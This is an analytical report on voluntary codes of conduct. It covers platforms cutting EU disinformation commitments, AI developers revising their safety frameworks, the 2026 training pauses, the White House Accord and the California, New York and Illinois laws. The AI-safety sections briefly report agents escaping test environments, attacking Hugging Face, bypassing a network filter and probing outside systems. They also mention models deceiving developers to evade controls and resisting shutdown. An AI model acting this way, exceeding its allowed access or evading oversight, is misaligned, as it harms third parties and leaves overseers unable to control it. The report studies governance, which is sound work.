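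The law has only partly absorbed the code. Signatories still write the rules and each chooses which to accept, but the law now requires audits of those choices. Nobody behind the code has legal power over a company that doesn't sign it, unlike the bodies that Britain designated to rate videos and games.

### The measures that companies dropped

In January 2025, while their request was pending, the companies filed new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International compared these with the 2022 lists. It counted 132 possible measures, including four commitments that have no subdivisions. The table adds up the group's figures for each company's services, so a measure that Meta accepted for both Facebook and Instagram counts twice.

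| Company | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change | Fact-checking measures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (LinkedIn, Bing, advertising) | 223 | 101 | −55% | None |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | 8 of its previous 11 |
| Google (Search, YouTube, advertising) | 216 | 155 | −28% | None |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger) | 292 | 253 | −13% | Facebook kept 9 of its previous 11 |
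| Total | 845 | 581 | −31% | |

The companies cut their subscriptions to fact-checking measures by 64%, to political advertising measures by 55% and to measures supporting researchers by 52%. They cut much less from the sections on running the code, such as maintaining its website and attending its task force. By 2025 these administrative measures made up just over half of all subscriptions. The overall cut of 31% therefore understates how much the companies withdrew from the other measures, where the cut was 44%.

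Some of the cuts have an innocent explanation. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) records that TikTok and Google's advertising service each dropped all 24 of their measures on political advertising, which together account for 18% of the total reduction. TikTok does not allow political advertisements, and Google had announced that it would stop selling them in the EU because of a separate law due in October 2025. TikTok still has to enforce its ban, however, and Democracy Reporting International found that politicians had got around it during the Romanian elections. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures.

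Other reasons were less convincing. LinkedIn dropped fact-checking as disproportionate to its risks, yet in its 2024 risk assessment it had rated election misinformation as likely and critical and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. Google said that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for Search and YouTube and that it had other tools, which it did not name in the document.

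TikTok kept some of its fact-checking promises only "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise". This condition is an example of the problem Maitland described in 1985. Meta kept most of its fact-checking promises but reserved the right to change them if it introduced Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. A withdrawal by Meta could therefore have released TikTok from its conditional promises too.

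### How well the companies had kept their promises

Independent reviewers had found fault with the companies' reports from the start. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) checked the first full set, from early 2023. Democracy Reporting International cites their work as evidence that the companies partly complied but left important gaps in their explanations and figures.

The most useful scores come from *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), a study for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. The study covers eight commitments and the companies' reports for January to June 2024, the year before recognition. Two reviewers separately scored each service's report on a common grid, then compared their findings. They also checked claims against outside sources where they could.

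| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Tools to identify disinformation | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Anonymised data for researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Rules for access to sensitive data | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| Cooperation with researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
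| Cooperation with fact-checkers | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Use of fact-checks in the service | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Information for fact-checkers | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

The scores measure how complete and verifiable the reports were, so a company that did good work but described it badly would score poorly. Botan and Meyer also caution readers to consider the particular risks of Microsoft's services when interpreting its results.

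The reviewers surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025 to find out how the measures worked in practice. The experts' answers sometimes contradicted the documentation. They rated Meta's support for researchers as excellent, while the reviewers rated it no higher than "partial" on the three research commitments. TikTok had the best-documented data access, but the experts rated its support for researchers as poor, and the reviewers noted that its application procedures were complicated.

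Some of these ratings rest on very few people. Of the fact-checkers surveyed, 18 assessed an agreement with Facebook, four assessed one with TikTok and two assessed one with YouTube (Botan, 2026, *Accountability in name only*). They complained most often that platforms did not tell them what happened after a fact-check, such as whether a post they had labelled false was then shown to fewer people, or how many fewer. Botan also lowers Google's two "high" scores to "partial", so even the favourable scores depend heavily on the assessor.

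### Fewer promises, or more honest ones

The prospect of audits may have led companies to withdraw promises they would otherwise have kept, or it may only have forced them to admit that they had never kept those promises.

Microsoft fits the second explanation well. It scored "low" on all eight commitments and then cut more commitments than any other company. Its LinkedIn service relied on a single fact-checking partner for all of Europe, according to EFCSN's *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*. The second explanation also fits the commitment to help set up and fund an independent body to vet researchers. Three of the four companies had scored "low" on access to sensitive data, the area that included this commitment, and all four dropped it. They may also have thought it redundant, because the DSA created a separate route through which researchers have been able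 to apply to national regulators for data since late October 2025.

Google is harder to explain this way. In the 2025 study it had the best scores for working with fact-checkers and using their findings, partly because it displayed fact-checks in information panels and tested their effects. It then withdrew from every fact-checking measure in the code. Even if Botan's lower scores are right, Google was doing some fact-checking work that it was no longer willing to commit to.

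There is also direct evidence that the audits mattered. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it left several commitments, and complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International replies that the code is easier to audit than the DSA because it specifies what to report. That is true of many measures, but it would not reassure a company's lawyers. The DSA already exposed LinkedIn to an audit of its risk measures in general, and each extra commitment added something an auditor could find missing.

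Democracy Reporting International describes WhatsApp and Messenger as in principle outside the DSA's scope. They cut their measures by only 9%, compared with about 15% at Facebook and Instagram. This difference is in the direction the first explanation predicts, but it is too small to prove much because the messaging apps had accepted far fewer measures to begin with.

A third possible explanation is American politics. EFCSN (2026) links the retreat to the 2024 presidential election, and on 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. But Meta then cut fewer of its European measures than any of the other three companies, so politics may explain when the companies made cuts better than how much they cut.

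In the same month, the companies had the hate speech code brought under the DSA, which made their compliance with it auditable too, so they were not avoiding all audits. One of its commitments is to review at least two thirds of hate speech reports within 24 hours, which a company can measure with its own records. Companies already have to deal with illegal hate speech, whereas disinformation is often legal and they disagree about what counts as success in fighting it.

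Legal force probably caused much of the withdrawal, and years of weak compliance help explain which promises companies dropped first. These two main explanations are compatible, because before an audit a company most wants to drop the promises it cannot show it has kept. The law also made withdrawal easy by limiting audits to the commitments each company had signed. American nuclear regulators avoided this problem in 1993 by applying their training rule to every licensed plant, including those outside the industry's programme. The DSA's general duty to reduce risks should have a similar effect, but only if the Commission asks companies what they are doing in place of the commitments they dropped.

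### The first audits and reports

The first reports with legal effect covered July to December 2025, and the companies published them in March 2026. A second set followed in September. Meta reported removing 5,455,002 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, according to Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026). It attributed 67,225 of these removals, or about 1%, to its rules on misinformation and inauthentic behaviour. As Medienmanager points out, such a figure does not measure how much Meta missed or how many people saw it.

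The Commission had a full year of reports and planned to discuss the commitments with the large platforms, but had not set a date. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that has long doubted the code's value, had complained in July that the code never defined success or failure and still lacked enforcement power of its own. The group also noted that the national regulators had not mentioned the code at their latest board meeting.

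Another weakness of the audits is that many auditors declined to judge matters that regulators were already investigating, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). KPMG, for example, gave no opinion on how TikTok protected minors, because regulators had more information than it did. This caution is understandable, but if auditors treat disinformation the same way, they will have the least to say about platforms already under investigation.

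Regulators have meanwhile focused on other subjects, namely children's safety and addictive design, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026). AliExpress was fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, which shows that breaking the DSA can be expensive, but a company deciding whether to restore its fact-checking commitments has no comparable fine to consider.

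Political pressure may also make a fine over disinformation less likely. The Trump administration has threatened trade retaliation if the EU fines American platforms, and Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, thinks this weakens the platforms' incentive to comply. In the economists' models, an industry does less when it doubts that the government will act, and the American threats are one source of that doubt.

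Organisations that have little to lose from an audit have continued to join the code. The French climate information group QuotaClimat joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). Such members can monitor and criticise the platforms from inside the code, but they cannot restore the measures that the platforms dropped.

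### The free-speech objection

A false claim about a candidate or a vaccine is often lawful. A government that could not ban it might still get a platform to hide it by approving a voluntary code and reminding the platform that the same authority can impose fines. The platform might then remove too much to avoid a fine, and the author of a removed post would find it hard to challenge a decision that was formally the company's own. Richard Wiley's campaign for a family viewing hour raised the same concern about American television in the 1970s.

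The Commission replies that the code fights the risks of disinformation "while fully upholding the freedom of speech", but does not explain how. Democracy Reporting International responds that fact-checkers have never been able to delete posts or control what a platform recommends, because the platforms make those decisions themselves. It adds that European countries have long balanced free speech against other interests, for example in Germany's ban on Holocaust denial.

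The first part of that answer covers complaints about fact-checkers but not the pressure the Commission can put on platforms. The German example concerns speech that is already illegal, so it does little to justify pressure over legal speech.

The strength of the objection depends on the measure. Opening data to researchers or labelling an advertisement does not suppress anyone's opinion, and attaching a fact-check to a post adds speech. Reducing a post's visibility is more troubling because the author may never find out. Platforms could address much of this concern by publishing how often they do this, why, and with what effect. Fact-checkers want the same information, but no company provided it in full in the 2024 reports.

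## AI developers' safety commitments since 2023: promises, compliance and revisions

The platforms that signed the European disinformation code cut back their promises shortly before auditors could check them. Frontier AI developers have also loosened some of their safety promises, mostly when no law enforced them. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training and OpenAI shelved a finished model, although no statute required them to.

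### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Other promises, such as prioritizing research on AI's risks to society, were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had broken them.

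Several of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best models of mid-2023. The companies also said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so they expected from the start that regulation might replace them.

Sixteen companies made a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others followed. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is a much stronger commitment than a promise to red-team models, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

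| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A company's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | 16 companies | 20 companies | One company |
| Most demanding promise | Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders | No development or deployment if risks stay above a threshold | Safeguards that grow stricter as a model becomes more capable |
| Who can change it | Nobody has a formal procedure, and each company interprets the text | The same, but each company sets and revises its thresholds | The company alone |
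| Penalty in the text | None | None | None |

Most of the practical detail is therefore in the frameworks, which are also the easiest documents to change. Some statutes now require frontier developers to publish and follow one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic responded to California's law by writing a separate compliance document alongside its existing policy. He takes this as a sign that a company may write one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real".

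### How well they complied

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored what the 16 companies had disclosed against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The rubric counts public evidence, so a company that scores zero here may still have guarded its model weights, and it may have good reasons not to describe its security. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing has strong security or none, so the promise gives them little assurance.

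In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all of the frameworks did not specify the level of capability at which the company would pause development, even though stopping was the companies' most demanding promise in Seoul.

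The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded companies on their general safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and no other company scored above a D. Because these grades cover more than compliance, they measure whether a company kept its commitments less directly than Wang and colleagues' scores do.

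Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing a safety report alongside it. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring its public commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, because the Seoul text did not create a body to rule on compliance.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes a useful test for this kind of gap from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An organisation is accountable if others can observe its conduct, if a competent body can make it explain itself, and if that body can impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although in practice they govern the most capable systems. He rated all six alone, using his own framework, and says that another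 analyst might reach different conclusions. The result is still clear for the British politicians' complaint, where there was some information, a little public argument and no consequence.

### The companies rewrite their frameworks

OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain stricter than the rival's. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying it would address the problem through its usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, objected to a less visible change, saying the company had narrowed its promise to test versions of its models that had been further trained for a particular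 purpose.

Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation two months earlier. It argued that some precautions do little for society if only one company takes them, so whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. But its next revision, in September 2025, mostly added commitments. The company began to track harmful manipulation, which is similar to the risk OpenAI had dropped, and the possibility that a model might resist being shut down.

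Meta published its first framework in February 2025, just before the deadline set in Seoul. The company promised to stop developing any model with "critical" risks that it could not reduce. The framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to meet the threshold. A dangerous model might therefore fall below the threshold because a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

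xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the same deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. Under the final framework, one test of whether a model was fit for release was that it should lie less than half the time on a benchmark for honesty. Critics thought this far too low a bar, and it is difficult to see what product it would keep off the market.

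Anthropic made the largest retreat from its commitments. In 2023 it had made the clearest promise of any developer, saying that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, the least careful would set the pace. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety improvement plans and regular risk reports.

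One objection to the change is that the pledge would have mattered only in a close race, because a company with a long lead loses little by pausing and hardly needs to bind itself in advance. The newsletter Transformer (2026) titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new policy also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for a company whose rivals were close behind.

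Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but every developer can make the same argument, and three of the five have now written some version of it into their frameworks. Maitland described this problem, and TikTok's conditional fact-checking promises in Europe were another example.

### Training pauses and a shelved model

The companies did more in 2026 than these texts would suggest. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In July, a large group of its agents had broken out of a test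 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

In September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. Within days, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

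OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Although a company has every reason to say that its restraint hurts its business, the claim is plausible here, since a developer that isn't training its best models loses ground to any rival that is.

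Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a less dependable source, adds that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

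Anthropic also now bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, to stop models from building their successors faster than people can study them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers. The wait Anthropic has adopted alone is less than a quarter as long as the one it says it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

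### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed to the first step of his plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI made the same pledge. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

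On 15 October 2026, Anthropic named METR as its main evaluator in *An update on independent evaluators*. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models and had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

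Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons and needs approval before it publishes.

These terms are much more precise than the 2023 promise of outside red-teaming, and METR could embarrass Anthropic if the company broke them. But the companies had wanted weaker terms. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Each company also chooses its own reviewers. thezvi thinks the pledge "has not entirely survived contact with reality", since employees can see things that the evaluators can't. That seems a fair reading of the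 pledge, but a little harsh on the result.

### Commitments, incidents or the threat of law

The framework commitments explain some of OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI tied its August pause of work on Astra to a level defined in its own framework, and a company with no such level might have found it easier to continue. The commitments explain much less of Anthropic's conduct, because Anthropic had removed its promise to pause nine months before it delayed a model. Anthropic also lacked the long lead that its new policy mentions. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

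Google made the same promises in Washington and Seoul, yet it reportedly released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This also suggests that the shared commitments did not cause the pauses, since one would then expect the companies that made them to behave more alike. However, Google's models may have been safer, or its safeguards better.

Incidents are the explanation that best fits OpenAI's pauses. Each of the two training pauses came within weeks of its agents reaching systems they should not have reached, and in September the company directly stopped the affected run. Such incidents also create legal and commercial risks unrelated to AI policy. Breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, customers may leave, and investors take notice. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions"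 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Anthropic denies that an incident caused its delay, but Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The denial is about the immediate cause, so these earlier breaches could still have changed what the company thought its security needed.

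The threat of federal regulation was weak when the pauses began. President Trump was resisting new AI safety rules and told the companies to police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and some states had passed laws, but the federal government was not close to ordering a pause. By the end of November the outlook had changed, because Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The prospect of such laws could have influenced Anthropic's November announcement, but it came too late to explain what OpenAI did in August.

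Amodei gives another explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice spreads because others want to hire the same people. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, the rivals "become much more interested". This might explain how a practice such as embedding evaluators passed from Anthropic to OpenAI. The only evidence is Amodei's own account, which benefits his company, and thezvi suspects that some recruits name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

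Incidents are therefore the best explanation for OpenAI's restraint, and its framework is a secondary one. Anthropic's restraint is harder to explain and may simply reflect its leaders' beliefs. Neither cause gives much assurance about the future, because leaders can change their minds and restraint prompted by an incident comes only after the harm is done.

Both companies now say they want rules for everyone. Amodei has asked Congress for his waiting period and for independent testing by an authority that could block unsafe models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. The company would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own figures. An agreement among the companies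 to observe such limits could face a challenge under the competition law that ended the broadcasters' rules on advertising time, which is one reason to want a statute.

Critics question the motive behind the proposed rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules aimed at firms with large legal departments would let the leading companies write the law and keep others out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. Both objections are relevant to who should draft the rules, but they do not show that the proposed rules are bad. A company that only wanted to protect its lead also had little reason to delay its own next model.

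### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with a page of signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
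- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 White House commitments.

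Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review observes that it contains no penalty, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not require anyone to publish an audit. The Accord also leaves open who counts as independent and what the auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* similarly notes the lack of a common testing method.

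Another limit is that the auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with modest controls that work could therefore get a better result than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. Responsible Care's outside auditors had much the same limit. The Accord's signatories are supposed to write standards together, and these could remove the limit for the Accord's auditors if they prove demanding.

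Near its end, the Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes the next line, in which the companies commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them. The first sentence is a very mild regulatory threat because it sets no deadline or test for failure. Congress, by contrast, gave the television industry a year to produce acceptable ratings. The signatories also interpreted the Accord differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

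The voluntary code persists for now, since private companies write the controls, choose the auditors and decide how to respond to a bad report. But the government has taken a small part in running it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the signatories, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement.

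| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

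In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the Accord itself nonbinding, which is also the safer description of the dates. The dates still improve on September's text because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, though checking whether the auditor is any good will take longer. Anthropic had METR in place before the dates were set, so it has less to do than a signatory starting from nothing.

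### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the task force met, King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended. The companies had helped draft the principles after a meeting in September at Dumfries House, the king's estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them.

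Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must remain in control. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles also call for developers and deployers to share a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which could matter in an argument about liability. Most of the rest is too general to test.

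Reports disagree about whether the companies formally signed the principles. LaCasse refers to signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that the companies agreed to the principles but none has formally signed, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says that the document has no list of signatories. Neither is a strong source, but they agree with each other and are consistent with the foundation's statement, in Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), that it did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles include no enforcement or duty to report, so they require less of the companies than the Accord does and far less than the Seoul commitments did.

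WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a more ambitious plan to use the country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The principles leave the hardest limits, such as those on biological weapons and on AI that copies itself, to international agreement of this kind.

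## Laws that take up AI developers' commitments

The White House Accord suggested in September 2026 that its steps might one day become law. By then, California had for nine months required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The three American laws require developers to do what their frameworks promise, but they don't set safety thresholds, and developers still decide what to promise.

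### California's framework duty

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed in September 2025, instead builds on the companies' frameworks. Legislators found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

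SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages models that it uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

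The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

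California has therefore absorbed the frameworks under government oversight. Private companies still write them, but their enforcement now rests on law. A large developer in California has to address every subject on the statutory list, whereas a signatory of the European disinformation code could drop a subject. The developer's commitments can still be weak. SB 53 does not require it to name a capability level at which it would stop, and almost none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had named one.

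When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

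SB 53 does not require outside review of a company's work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version that would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the final law omitted them. Officials will therefore depend heavily on employees to learn of broken promises. The law bars retaliation against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a violation to the state's attorney general. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

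### Breaking a framework and weakening it

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that if a model could help make biological weapons, an outside laboratory will test its safeguards before release. In March the company finds this capability in a new model. In April it releases the model without the outside test because a rival is about to launch.

If a company breaks its own framework, California's SB 53 allows only the attorney general to sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million depending on how serious the violation is. If the company also claimed in its release report that it had followed the framework, that would probably be a second violation. The law gives no official the power to block a model or take it off the market.

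A more careful company would change its framework first. In March, it would replace its promise of an outside test with a promise to test the safeguards itself, and publish the new text with the justification that outside tests take too long. In April, it would release the model after its own staff had run the tests. The company would have complied with SB 53. Its release report would have to tell the public that no outside evaluator took part, but no official would decide whether the justification was sound.

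SB 53 also does not specify which version of its framework binds a company during the 30 days it has to publish changes. A company might weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 10 March and publish those terms on 30 March. A court might well hold the company to the version on its website when the model was released, since the law requires a developer to publish the framework it follows, but the developer could argue otherwise.

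These examples are realistic. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, although it keeps a separate document for complying with the law. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer that only just counts as large, and releasing a model a few weeks earlier could be worth far more.

The law still makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. Before 2026 a company could ignore its framework and face only criticism. Now it must follow the framework or publish a revised version with reasons, which employees, customers and legislators can later cite against it. This requirement protects the public best when a framework is specific, but it also gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague.

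Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of model weights or loss of control counts as such an incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. Without physical harm or a catastrophe, an incident qualifies only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents met these conditions when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

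### New York and Illinois

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows California's law closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first breach and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

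Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses much of the same text and adds a compulsory audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, even though the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
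|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
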